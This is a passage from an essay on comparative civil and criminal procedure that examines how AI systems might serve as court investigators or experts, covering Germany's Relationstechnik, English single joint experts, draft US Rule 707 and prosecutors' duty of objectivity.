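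The production principle depends on what the parties tell the court and each other. Under section 138, in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's translation, each party must give a complete and truthful account of the facts and respond to the other's. The court treats a fact as admitted if the other side doesn't dispute it. A party may claim ignorance only of things it neither did nor perceived, so a defendant can't claim not to know whether he was driving.

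Section 139 stops this from catching out badly prepared parties. The judge has to discuss the facts and the law with the parties, ask questions, and get them to fill gaps, name their evidence and make the right applications. The judge must give these hints as early as possible and record them, because only the court file can prove that a hint was given. According to *Der strukturierte Parteivortrag* (Mielke, 2022), courts have also been able to use this section since 2020 to structure a case and separate its issues. *Abschlussbericht Zivilprozess Zukunft*, a German reform report, recommends further widening the duty to give hints.

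Schmidt sees a tension between this duty and the disposition principle. A judge who tells a plaintiff that she could have claimed more leaves the choice to her, but also helps her against her opponent.

German judges can order some evidence without a party's request. Section 142 lets them demand documents from a party or an outsider, but only documents that one of the parties has mentioned. Section 144 lets them inspect objects and places and appoint experts, although they can't force a party to let them inspect a home. Outsiders must comply only if the court can reasonably expect it of them.

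The French code of civil procedure sets similar limits. Under article 4, the parties' claims define the dispute, and under article 5 the judge must decide everything they claim and nothing else. Article 7 bars the judge from relying on facts outside the debate, but lets the judge use facts within it that neither party specifically relied on. If a driver files a garage invoice to prove he owns the car, a French judge may also take the repair cost from it. Article 10 lets the judge order any lawful investigative measure, such as an expert's inspection, without a party's request, but the code forbids judges to use such measures to make up for a party's failure to produce proof.

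Article 7 matters more when an AI system reads the file. A judge with hundreds of pages of annexes will notice few facts that the lawyers didn't mention, but an AI system might pick out dozens. A judge's AI assistant could therefore change what the case is about even if it never searched outside the file.

German family and administrative courts often have to establish the facts themselves. If separated parents agree that their child is doing well at school, a family court deciding on custody can still ask the school, whereas a civil court would normally have to accept the undisputed fact. Family disputes about money mostly follow the civil rules. In a divorce case, the court investigates, but it may use a fact that neither spouse raised only if the fact helps to preserve the marriage or the spouse seeking the divorce doesn't object.

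Even German administrative courts can't go beyond the claim. Such a rule would probably have kept the British miner Hubble from losing an award the minister had not disputed.

### How a German judge decides what needs proof

German judges choose which facts to investigate by a method called the *Relationstechnik*, or "relationship technique", which the courts teach to all trainee lawyers. Suppose a woman sues her cousin for repayment of a €75,000 loan. He says that the money was a gift and that he spent it on a boat, while she says he spent it on a van. The judge works through the case as follows:

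1. The judge assumes that everything the plaintiff says is true and asks whether any legal rule would then give her what she wants. A lender can demand her money back, so the claim survives. If no rule supported it, she would lose without any evidence being heard.
2. The judge assumes that the defendant's account is true and asks whether it would defeat the claim. A gift doesn't have to be repaid, so it would. If his account made no difference, she would win without any evidence.
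3. The judge compares the two accounts and picks out the facts that are both disputed and material, meaning that they could change the result. Whether the money was a loan is on this list. What he bought with it is disputed but immaterial.
4. The judge hears evidence only on the facts on the list, and then applies the legal rule to the facts.

Maxeiner (2010), in *It's the Law!*, compares the elements of the legal rule to a pair of spectacles, since the judge disregards anything not visible through them. The list of points to be proved often gets shorter at an early hearing, where the judge in effect asks each party whether it seriously means to dispute a point. A bare denial usually isn't enough to put a point in dispute. The judge also needs no evidence of facts that are generally known, that the law presumes, or that other undisputed facts already establish.

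A judge cannot tell which facts matter without knowing which rule applies, but choosing the rule depends on the facts. Maxeiner warns that a court that settles on a rule too early may overlook facts that would have led to a different result, while one that waits too long may investigate facts that turn out not to matter. German judges deal with this by keeping other rules in reserve and leaving every final decision until the last hearing.

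Maxeiner admires the *Relationstechnik*, but he relies partly on what German judges told him and on an international ranking that put Germany's legal system far above America's for efficiency. Neither source separates the effect of the method from the effects of the other things German courts do. A court could still use the method to limit an AI investigator to searching for facts on the list of disputed and material points. The judge would have to be able to reopen the list, because an early mistake about the law would otherwise keep the investigator from looking for evidence that might correct it.

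### The missing repair bill

Bohlander's collision case tests that limit. The court dismisses the plaintiff's claim for DM 25,000 without hearing his witnesses, because he offers no proof of what the repairs cost. This is a judgment on the merits, so he can't simply sue again if he later finds the bill.

In practice the case would seldom end so abruptly, because the judge would have to warn the plaintiff about the gap first. The judge could also appoint an expert under section 144 or, if there were some facts to start from, estimate the damages under section 287. If the plaintiff named a witness on the day of the hearing, the court could refuse to hear the witness unless the plaintiff had brought them along and there would be no significant delay. The dismissal is easiest to defend if the plaintiff ignored a warning.

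Suppose an AI investigator could obtain the garage's bill in seconds. The defendant also disputes who was driving, who had the right of way and who owns the damaged car, so the court would then have to hear the witnesses it had been able to skip, which could easily add a day in court.

The plaintiff would gain most, provided he could prove the rest of his case. He could recover up to DM 19,000 if the bill was for that amount, but if it was for DM 31,000, he could still recover no more than DM 25,000 unless he increased his claim. The defendant would lose a defence that had required no effort from him, although Bohlander calls it risky to rely on the other side's weak case and says that defendants nearly always name their own witnesses. The bill could also help the defendant, for example if it was dated before the crash.

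Over many cases, such searches would probably favour plaintiffs, who usually have more to prove, and especially those with a careless lawyer or none. Insurers that defend these claims would lose some cases that they now win because evidence is missing. That seems fair if the plaintiff forgot the bill. But he may have left it out on purpose, perhaps because it also lists work he wants to keep private and he would rather lose the claim than have it read in court. The production principle lets him make that choice, and an AI investigator that fetched the bill anyway would deprive him of it.

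A hint from the judge would usually work as well as an AI search. The plaintiff probably has the bill or can get a copy with a phone call, and he can decide whether to produce it. The search is more useful than a hint mainly when someone else has the document and won't hand it over.

### When judges look things up

Judges already search beyond the evidence, and the internet has made this easy. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), an American federal appeals court heard a complaint from a prisoner with acid reflux that staff gave him his medicine at hours that didn't fit his meals. He had no lawyer or medical expert, and the expert evidence against him came from a prison doctor who was also a defendant. Judge Richard Posner looked up the medicine on medical websites and found advice to take it shortly before eating. The court sent part of the case back for further proceedings.

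Posner said he was using the websites only to show that there was a real dispute about the facts, not to settle it. Judge David Hamilton, dissenting, replied that an appeals court shouldn't gather its own evidence, and worried about how judges would decide when to search and which websites to trust. Judge Ilana Rovner thought the prisoner's own account of his pain was enough for the case to continue. Her view suggests that the research was unnecessary, but it doesn't answer Posner's point about inequality, because in another case the prisoner's account might not be enough.

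In 2024 a Dutch judge went further by using ChatGPT to help estimate a loss. The dispute was over a roof extension that shaded a neighbour's solar panels. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT to estimate how long the panels would last and what electricity cost, and mentioned this in the judgment without reproducing the exchange. Dutch law, like German law, lets judges use generally known facts that no party has proved. The price of electricity may qualify, since anyone can check it. The working life of panels installed years earlier is closer to a question for an expert, and the parties couldn't check ChatGPT's answer because they hadn't seen it.

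The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025) concerned how far common knowledge can replace proof. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car for over an hour on a day that reached 98°F (37°C). She had parked in the shade and lowered all four windows a few inches, and an animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine". The prosecution didn't prove how hot it was inside the car. The appeals court ordered an acquittal by two votes to one because common knowledge couldn't replace that proof.

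LawSites' *Should Courts Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the dissenting judge, Joshua Deahl, asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car in that heat for an hour and twenty minutes with the windows down a few inches. He thought everyone knows that such conditions harm a dog. His question left out the shade and the dog's apparent good health, the two facts the majority found most important. Whoever writes the question can therefore narrow an inquiry as much as a rule of procedure does, usually without meaning to.

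The majority tested ChatGPT on one of the court's older cases, in which prosecutors had failed to prove that a stolen ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT put its value at $3,000 to $5,000. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to produce evidence that the defendant can challenge at trial, and ChatGPT's estimate wasn't that kind of evidence, though it may well have been right. Both the majority and Deahl doubted that ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge. The National Law Review reports that the third judge wrote separately about the benefits and risks of AI for courts.

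The majority did its own research. It found a government web page on how much trees cool the air and suggested that the inside of the car could have been as cool as 73°F. That figure is doubtful because the web page was about outdoor air, and a parked car can be much hotter than the air around it. The court said it was not vouching for its sources and that testing at trial might have debunked them. It used them only to show that common sense can be wrong.

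A court risks less by using its own research to show that a question is still open than by using it to answer the question. Posner and the *Ross* majority said they were only showing that a question was open. But even that can change who wins, because reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal in a criminal trial. A judge who finds something important should normally let the parties respond to it, or send the question back to a court that can hear evidence.

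### Searching beyond the pleadings

Kuo-Chang Huang's *Introducing Discovery into Civil Law* (2003) gives the best argument for a wider search. Huang argues that civil procedure in continental Europe falsely assumes both parties can gather evidence equally well. Neither the parties' duty to tell the truth nor the judge's duty to give hints corrects this imbalance. A patient who suspects a surgical mistake may not know which hospital record to ask for, and a hint that she needs more evidence won't help her identify it. Huang adds that these courts demand a high standard of proof and reserve the power to investigate for themselves, although they also want to save time. The patient therefore carries the burden of proof but has to rely on a busy judge to get the evidence.

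An AI investigator could ease this conflict, because a thorough search would take little of the judge's time. But Huang wants to give the parties rights of discovery, mostly against each other and not against outsiders. He notes that Japan first tried weaker remedies, such as lowering the burden of proof for parties who couldn't reach the evidence, and then, in its 1996 code, gave parties more power to obtain documents and question each other. A court could similarly use AI to help the patient identify the records she needs and leave her to request them. That would improve accuracy and equality while reducing party autonomy less than an independent search would.

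The effect on settlement is harder to predict. Huang argues that parties settle more easily when both know the evidence. But some people settle to keep something out of court. If an employer and a dismissed manager both want to avoid publicity about an affair at work, the risk that the system will find it gives them a reason to settle before the search begins, but they have less to gain by settling once the affair is in the file. German judges propose settlement terms after summarising the case, and a judge who had seen private material might reveal it through the size of the proposed payment.

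Privacy is a stronger objection. Section 142 limits document orders to material that a party has mentioned, so the court has a specific reason to disturb the person who holds it. An AI investigator with access to a garage's database could read every customer's records while looking for one bill. A search of the plaintiff's social media might reveal that he exaggerated his injuries, but it would also expose his friends, religion and health. A wealthy insurer may run such a search anyway, but letting the court run one for every defendant would make the parties more equal by reducing the privacy of them all.

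Surprise is easier to prevent. Under section 139, a German court must warn the parties before deciding on a significant point that one of them overlooked, and must let them respond. *Imagining Judges that Apply Law* (Maxeiner, 2009) calls the ban on surprise decisions the "golden rule" of German civil justice. The same rule could apply to anything an AI finds, although the parties would need time to examine a large batch of new documents, which would use up some of the time the search saved.

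Bohlander warned that a judge who starts investigating may look biased. A fixed rule that every plaintiff with a missing document gets the same search would look fairer than a judge's decision to help one of them, but it would still help whichever side has more to prove. A court could also have the system look for evidence against the claim, but each extra search would bring the process closer to a full investigation that neither party wanted.

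In ordinary civil cases, a court should first give a party a hint, and allow a search only if the party then asks for help with evidence it can't reach. A family court protecting a child, or an administrative court checking a public body, has good reason to search without being asked.

### A written mandate

The court could set these limits in a written order before the search starts. In the collision case, suppose the plaintiff has asked the garage for the bill and received no answer. The order might contain the following terms:

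1. The system answers one question, which is what it cost to repair the damage from this collision. The judge takes the question from the list of disputed and material facts and shows both parties the wording first.
2. The search starts only after the judge has pointed out the missing proof and the plaintiff has shown that he can't obtain it himself.
3. The system may ask the garage for the invoice, job sheet and photographs of this car. It may not look at other customers' records, social media or anyone's phone. A judge must sign any order that compels the garage to answer.
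4. The system also checks those records for signs that the bill is too high, such as earlier damage to the same parts.
5. If the system finds something outside the question, such as a lease suggesting that the plaintiff doesn't own the car, it tells both parties but not the judge. Either party may then raise it.
6. The system doesn't advise either party to change a claim or defence. Any hint comes from the judge and goes into the court file.
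7. The system logs every request, including those that fail. Both parties receive the log and the documents before the judge relies on them.
8. The search ends after fourteen days, or earlier if the garage has supplied everything. If the system finds no bill, it reports where it looked and doesn't conclude that the repair never happened.
9. Only the judge may widen the search, in writing and after hearing both parties.

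The garage could enforce much of the third term by sending only the records for this car, which is safer than giving the system access to the whole database and telling it not to look at the rest.

The fifth term is the hardest to get right. It preserves the parties' control over the facts, but it would also let them hide something together, such as evidence that they staged the crash to defraud an insurer. The court could make an exception for signs of serious crime or harm to someone outside the case, but the order would have to define it narrowly. In a custody case the court would have to drop the term, because parents must not be able to agree to hide a danger to their child from the judge.

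## Appointing the fact-finder: court experts and single joint experts

Whoever chooses a neutral fact-finder can influence the result, even if a written mandate can limit what the fact-finder looks for. Courts already have this problem with human experts such as surveyors and doctors. In Germany the judge normally picks the expert. In England opponents often have to share a single joint expert, and in the United States each side usually hires its own.

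### German courts choose the expert

Suppose a homeowner says that a builder's bad work caused damp in her new extension. A German judge who can't tell whether she is right will appoint an expert. According to Bohlander, the judge usually asks the parties to agree on someone, but they very often can't, so the judge chooses from lists that chambers of commerce and other organisations supply. The homeowner has to prove the defect, so she pays an advance to the court, which pays the expert, but paying gives her no say in the choice. She can recover the money from the builder if she wins.

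Either party can challenge the appointment, ask the court to remove an expert who is slow or incompetent, or request a second expert. The judge has discretion over these requests, although a refusal is sometimes a ground for appeal. An expert who takes sides can lose the fee. Section 839a of the civil code, the subject of *Civil Liability of Court-Appointed Experts in German Law*, also lets a party sue an expert whose wrong opinion caused a loss, but only if the expert acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

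The builder may still hire his own expert, but the court treats that expert's report as part of the builder's pleadings, and the builder has to ask for a court expert to confirm it, as Chambers explains. According to a guide by the International Association of Defense Counsel, the court's expert must consider the builder's report and generally attends the hearing, where the builder's expert can help the builder question him. But Bohlander, writing in the 1990s, says that courts summoned experts only in exceptional cases and otherwise relied on the written report.

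Langbein admired this arrangement. He called experts "judges' aides" and thought good ones would build a reputation with judges and so get more work. That is a better incentive than pleasing a client, but it rewards experts for satisfying judges, who often can't tell whether a technical opinion is right.

Allen feared that experts become "secret judges", who in effect decide the case while the judge signs the judgment. He complained that judges often use stock phrases to explain why they follow an expert. He also thought judges avoid appointing experts to protect their own authority.

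Bohlander replies that German judges appoint experts quite often, and that he never felt he was giving away his power to decide. If a report was unconvincing or a layman couldn't understand it, the judge would send it back or find another expert. Judges who see the same kinds of dispute repeatedly also get better at checking the reports. He asks what the alternative would be, since judges can't all study medicine and structural engineering.

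His reply addresses reports with obvious flaws, but not reports that are clear, convincing and wrong, which a language model is especially likely to produce. A judge who reads a fluent AI report on damp may have no reason to send it back.

### One expert for both sides in England

Lord Woolf, the judge whose reports of 1995 and 1996 led to England's present civil procedure rules, thought experts were a major cause of expense and delay. Each side hired its own, and too many argued for their client instead of helping the court. Woolf wanted every expert's first duty to be to the court, and he wanted opponents to share an expert where they could.

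*The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* put this into effect in April 1999. Under rule 35.7, if two or more parties want expert evidence on the same issue, the court may order them to use one expert. If they can't agree on whom to use, the court may choose from a list they have prepared or decide on another way to select the expert. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, which accompanies the rules, courts are to use only one expert where possible.

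Parties who share an expert can still ask different questions. Under rule 35.8, *Instructions to a single joint expert* (2015), each party may send its own instructions but must copy them to the other at the same time. The court can cap the fee in advance and make the parties pay that amount into court. Unless the court orders otherwise, the expert can demand the whole fee from either party.

After the report arrives, each party may send the expert written questions under rule 35.6. A party normally has 28 days, can send questions only once, and may ask only for clarification. The answers become part of the report.

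In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal considered what happens when these questions aren't enough. A car had hit a seven-year-old boy, who would need care for the rest of his life. Law Gazette's *Practice* reports that the driver admitted liability but disputed whether the care had to be full-time. Both sides agreed to instruct one occupational therapist. The driver's side disliked her recommendations and asked to use a second expert. The judge refused and, according to Litigation Letter's *Instructing Second Expert*, suggested written questions instead.

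The Court of Appeal overruled the judge. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* recounts that Woolf, who gave the leading judgment, called the joint expert only the "first step". A party with reasons that are "not fanciful" may get a second opinion, but may be limited to written questions if the claim is small. The two experts should then try to narrow their differences, and should testify at trial only as a last resort. According to isurv's *Daniels v Walker*, Woolf also preferred the parties to agree on the joint expert's instructions but saw nothing wrong with separate ones if they couldn't.

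The courts still apply this approach. *The Single Joint Expert and Lord Woolf's staggered approach* (Mosby, 2024) describes an appeal by a man who wanted to use his own expert as well as the joint one. The appeal judge held that the first judge had refused his request too early, without the evidence needed for a reliable decision.

In *Peet v Mid-Kent*, a 2001 hospital negligence case, the Court of Appeal made joint experts the norm for non-medical evidence. Litigation Letter's *Joint Single Experts* reports that cross-examining them should normally be unnecessary. The court also held that one side can't meet a joint expert in private unless the other side agrees.

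It is hard to say how much money or time joint experts have saved. In an early evaluation, published in 2001, the Lord Chancellor's Department thought they had worked well and had probably helped parties settle sooner, but it had no clear figures on costs. The 1999 reforms also introduced stricter timetables and new rules on what parties must do before they sue, so comparing cases from before and after the reforms can't isolate the effect of sharing an expert. A court that introduces AI experts could avoid this problem by first using them in a random half of suitable cases.

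### How the hiring side affects experts

There is better evidence for Woolf's belief that experts lean towards the side that hires them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

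The 108 experts all received the same four real case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored every offender on two standard tests of how dangerous he was. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, rather than half. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that the gap was wider on the more subjective test.

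Studies of real cases can't separate this effect from the way lawyers choose experts, a problem discussed in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* For example, a prosecutor may hire a psychologist who already thinks most offenders are dangerous. Murrie and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding which side each expert would think had hired them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts start to feel part of a team and give more weight to evidence that helps it.

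However, the experiment had no group working for a court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored offenders too high, the defence's scored them too low, or both. It also doesn't show that a neutral expert would have predicted the offenders' behaviour more accurately. Appointing an expert for the court removes a client's influence, but not the influence of the expert's own views.

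An AI expert would be easier to test for this bias. A court could give the same model the same file twice, saying once that the homeowner wants the report and once that the builder does. If the answers differed, the court could reject the model or not tell it who requested the report.

### Why American judges seldom appoint experts

American federal judges can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge may choose anyone who consents to serve, whether or not the parties agree on that person. The expert must report any findings to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert to testify and cross-examine him or her. Both sides can still bring their own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the court's expert in shares the judge sets.

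Few judges use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 report. Only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed an expert, and more than half of those had done so only once. Yet 87 percent thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

The judges thought appointing an expert was for unusual cases and were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation of the evidence. They also often learned too late that they needed an expert, had trouble finding a suitable neutral one, and didn't know who should pay if one party was poor.

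When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. This fits Allen's fear of secret judges, but it would also happen if the experts were usually right.

AI could remove much of the practical difficulty of appointing experts, because a model is available immediately and costs little to run, but judges would still be reluctant to interfere. If AI still led to many more appointments, a single expert opinion would settle cases in which two experts now argue, so the quality of the appointment process would matter more.

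### American rules on AI evidence

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a stricter version of draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, the proposed reliability test for AI output. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

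Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee responsible for the draft held a panel of specialists on 15 October 2026, where speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

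The Justice Department opposes the proposed rule, saying that existing rules already cover the problem, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a fear that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts the rule would require. On the other side, some lawyers warn that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value.

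The committee is also drafting a rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that AI fabricated a recording would first have to offer some evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. The committee may never adopt the rule, because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey reported dealing with such a challenge.

Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that Ontario's civil rules committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would go further, requiring parties to disclose the AI system, how its developer trained it, and the prompts.

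Draft Rule 707 puts the burden of showing reliability on the party that offers the evidence. If the court appointed the AI expert, neither party would be offering its report, so the court itself would have to establish that the report was reliable. The committee's notes on the draft contain a useful checklist for this: whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to the system, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works.

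### Appointing an AI expert

For the homeowner's case, the German method of choosing from a list is probably the best way to pick the model. A public body would test specific model versions on past building disputes where the cause of the damage is known, and list the ones that did well. The judge would choose from the list, and each party could object, for example because the builder's insurer owns a stake in the supplier. Leaving the choice to the parties would favour whichever of them goes to court more often. An insurer with hundreds of damp claims would soon learn which model tends to attribute damp to condensation rather than to the builder's work. The list would need models from several suppliers so that the courts didn't depend on one.

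The English rules are a better guide to writing the question. Each party would draft its own version and send it to the other. The homeowner might ask whether the missing damp-proof layer caused the damp, while the builder might ask whether poor ventilation did. The judge would add a neutral version, such as what caused the damp and how much each cause contributed. The court could run all three versions and give both parties all the answers. If the conclusion changed with the wording, the judge would know not to rely on it. Neither party should be able to question the court's system in private, just as neither can meet a joint expert alone.

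The expert's cost includes more than the model, because somebody has to visit the house, take moisture readings and perhaps lift the floor. The German rule would make the homeowner pay for this in advance, which could stop her from suing. The court could instead split the advance between the parties, or pay it if one party can't afford a share, and decide at the end who bears the cost.

The German penalties for careless experts wouldn't work on a model, because it has no fee to lose and nobody can sue it. A human surveyor should therefore check the report, sign it and take responsibility for it. That would also give the parties someone to cross-examine.

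Each side should be free to use its own AI to challenge the report, and stopping them would be almost impossible anyway. The homeowner might use hers to find that the report relied on moisture readings from the wrong wall. She could ask the surveyor about this in writing, or raise it earlier if the court let the parties comment on a draft. The court could treat her AI's output as German courts treat a party's report, as argument and not as evidence. A party who ran a model fifty times and filed the best answer would then gain less, because the answer would count only if it pointed to a mistake that others could check.

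A party with a serious objection should still be able to get a second human opinion, as in *Daniels v Walker*. Otherwise a mistake that the AI system and the surveyor both missed might decide the case.

### Comparing costs in a building-defect claim

The table compares three ways to deal with the homeowner's £80,000 claim. Every figure in the table is assumed. A surveyor charges £200 an hour, each side's lawyer charges £250 an hour, and the case goes to trial.

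| Assumed cost | Two party experts | Single joint expert | AI expert with a surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and report | £10,000 | £5,000 | £3,100 |
| Written questions | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Meeting between experts | £2,400 | £0 | £0 |
| Experts' day at trial | £3,200 | £0 | £0 |
| Lawyers' work on expert evidence | £5,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Total | £20,600 | £8,500 | £6,600 |

A human expert spends 25 hours on the inspection and report. With the AI system, the surveyor spends eight hours at the house and six checking the report, and the system costs £300 to run.

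Most of the saving comes from having one expert instead of two. Replacing two party experts with a joint expert saves £12,100, while using AI for part of the joint expert's work saves only another £1,900.

That second saving could easily disappear if parties trusted the AI report less than a joint expert's. Suppose a challenge adds £13,100 by requiring a second expert's report, a meeting between the experts, a day at trial for both, and as much work for the lawyers as in the first column. If parties challenged 10 percent of joint experts' reports and 25 percent of AI reports, the average cost would be about £9,800 with a joint expert and £9,900 with AI.

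## Making the investigator search on both sides: the prosecutor's duty of objectivity

In a dispute over damp, both sides can check the expert's work as it proceeds. A criminal suspect often can't, because the police may gather evidence for months before he knows he is a suspect. Many legal systems therefore give investigating officials a duty of objectivity, which requires them to look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates him. An AI system working for the police or a prosecutor would do part of this searching, so it matters how well human officials fulfil the duty and how anyone could check whether the AI does.

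### What the law requires

Germany's code of criminal procedure states the duty most plainly. Section 160(2) requires the public prosecution office to "ascertain both incriminating and exonerating circumstances", in the English translation from juris, a German legal publisher, and to secure evidence that might otherwise disappear. Under section 163a(2), investigators must also take any important evidence that the accused requests in his defence. For example, if a man accused of robbing a shop says he was on a bus at the time, he can ask for the bus company's video, and the investigators should get it before the company deletes it. According to Fondation Robert Schuman, since Germany abolished the investigating judge, the prosecution office has led the search for both kinds of evidence and decided alone whether to charge.

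In France, the duty binds the investigating judge, who neither prosecutes the case nor tries it. Article 81 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure, as translated by French Business Law, requires the judge to take whatever steps he or she considers useful for finding the truth. The judge must investigate *à charge et à décharge*, for and against the suspect. *Le juge d'instruction face au pouvoir*, a study of how French films portray investigating judges, links their wide powers to this task. French Business Law's *Article 82-1 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure* adds that the parties may ask for specific steps, such as hearing a named witness or visiting the scene. A judge who refuses a request must give reasons.

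The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), goes further in its wording. Article 54(1)(a) obliges the Prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances "equally". Buisman (2014), in *The Prosecutor's Obligation to Investigate Incriminating and Exonerating Circumstances Equally*, notes that the earlier tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia only required prosecutors to disclose material that they actually knew might suggest innocence. The ICC prosecution office's rules, in vLex's *Chapter 3. Specific duties*, apply the duty to every step in planning and carrying out an investigation. "Equally" can only sensibly mean equal care in looking, not equal amounts of evidence, since there may be very little exonerating evidence to find when a suspect is guilty.

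England puts the duty on the investigator, usually the police. *Disclosure*, by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, quotes a code of practice that tells investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. The CPS's *Disclosure Manual* explains what "reasonable" excludes. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that a search needs "an identifiable basis", so police can't go through someone's life in the hope of finding something. If they need medical records, they should consider whether one month's records would be enough. Since January 2026 they have also had to start by presuming that asking for a victim's counselling records is unnecessary.

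American law requires less. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant if it could affect the verdict or sentence. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) makes them responsible for what the police on the case know, even if the police never told them. But a duty to disclose doesn't require anyone to look for evidence. Under a 2009 American Bar Association ethics opinion quoted by Buisman, the rule on disclosure ordinarily requires no further investigation unless the prosecutor is closing his eyes to evidence that exists. An American prosecutor would have to give the defence the bus video if the police had it, but the disclosure rules would not make the police ask for it.

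### Whether officials keep to it

The harshest assessment is Buisman's study of the ICC. She examined the cases then pending and concluded that the Prosecutor had not fully investigated either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence in any of them. In one Kenyan case, for example, William Ruto's defence argued that evidence placing him away from the alleged planning meetings was readily available. Buisman had worked on the defence of another accused man, Germain Katanga, so she isn't a neutral reviewer. But the judges made a similar point when they acquitted Mathieu Ngudjolo in 2012, noting that the defence, not the prosecution, had produced documents showing the correct ages and military status of prosecution witnesses.

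Buisman suggests that the defence is better placed to look for exonerating evidence, and she doubts whether the duty of objectivity can work under any conditions. But her account of the Katanga case shows the difficulty with relying on the defence. The Prosecutor opened the Congo investigation in June 2004, and Katanga had no permanent lawyer until November 2007, so for more than three years only the prosecution could have searched on his behalf. When his lawyers started, the authorities denied them access for two weeks to potential witnesses in a Kinshasa prison.

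Research on national prosecutors covers their working conditions more than what they miss. Hodgson (2001), in *Police, the Prosecutor and the Juge D'Instruction*, used observation, interviews and questionnaires to study how French prosecutors and investigating judges supervise the police. In her account, they supervise largely on paper, reading what the police send and seldom directing what the police look for. Caseloads alone make closer supervision difficult. In 2002 France had 562 investigating judges and about 60,000 open investigations, or more than 100 for each judge.

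For *Guilty pleas in an inquisitorial setting*, Soubise observed and interviewed French prosecutors who use two procedures, dating from 1999 and 2004, that rest on the defendant's confession. A busy prosecutor with a confession has little reason to look for evidence of innocence, even though people sometimes confess falsely. None of this shows how often investigators miss such evidence, because researchers rarely know what a more thorough search would have found.

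England's failures are easier to see because trials have collapsed in public. In December 2017 prosecutors dropped the rape case against Liam Allan, a student, in the middle of his trial. The police had said that about 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone contained nothing the defence needed, but some of them undermined the accusation. The Attorney General's 2018 review, quoted in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* (2018), called such collapses unfair to both complainants and defendants. Peters & Peters' *The importance of raising all reasonable lines of inquiry early* (2024) reports that new guidelines issued in 2022 extend the duty to material held by others, such as social media companies. *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2024) is a later edition.

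In the Allan case, the police had already obtained the decisive evidence but failed to read it properly or pass it on. Software that can read 40,000 messages could help a great deal with that kind of failure, but it would help less if the police had never asked for the phone.

### Building a case while doubting it

Critics of the duty think it asks too much of one person. Suppose a warehouse burns down, and a prosecutor spends six months gathering evidence that the owner set the fire for the insurance money. The duty requires her to keep asking whether someone else set it, or no one did. Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates suggests that her incentives may also work against the duty, because a searcher rewarded for a result can lose by finding evidence that cancels it out. The objection is strongest in Germany, where the same office investigates and prosecutes. But separating the two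 roles does not guarantee objectivity, since France does so in serious cases and the duty still failed in the Outreau affair.

But an official's career need not depend on convictions. German prosecutors are career officials who don't stand for election, and a weak case can embarrass them. Under section 156 of the German code, they can't withdraw charges after the court has opened the main proceedings, so a prosecutor who ignored an alibi may have to watch the case fail in open court. Superiors can also read the file and send it back for more work.

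In England, a prosecutor from a separate organisation also reviews the police investigation. According to guidelines summarised by Foundry Chambers, a group of barristers, prosecutors may question any part of the investigation. Prosecutors should also object if the officer in charge of disclosure hasn't searched relevant material properly or can't say why. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers to advise the police to follow reasonable lines of inquiry they have neglected. YJLC's *AG's Guidelines on Disclosure* nevertheless asks whether the guidelines leave investigators too much discretion.

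Incentives and review probably keep many officials honest about the evidence they have. They work less well for evidence nobody looked for, because the reviewer usually sees only the file. If the police never contacted the bus company, the file may not mention a bus. A career system can also reward clearing cases quickly, which discourages the extra searching the duty requires. Review would be more effective if investigators had to write down what they hadn't done. The CPS manual already covers part of this, since prosecutors should tell the court and the defence when they have decided not to request material from a third party.

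### Turning the duty into instructions for a machine

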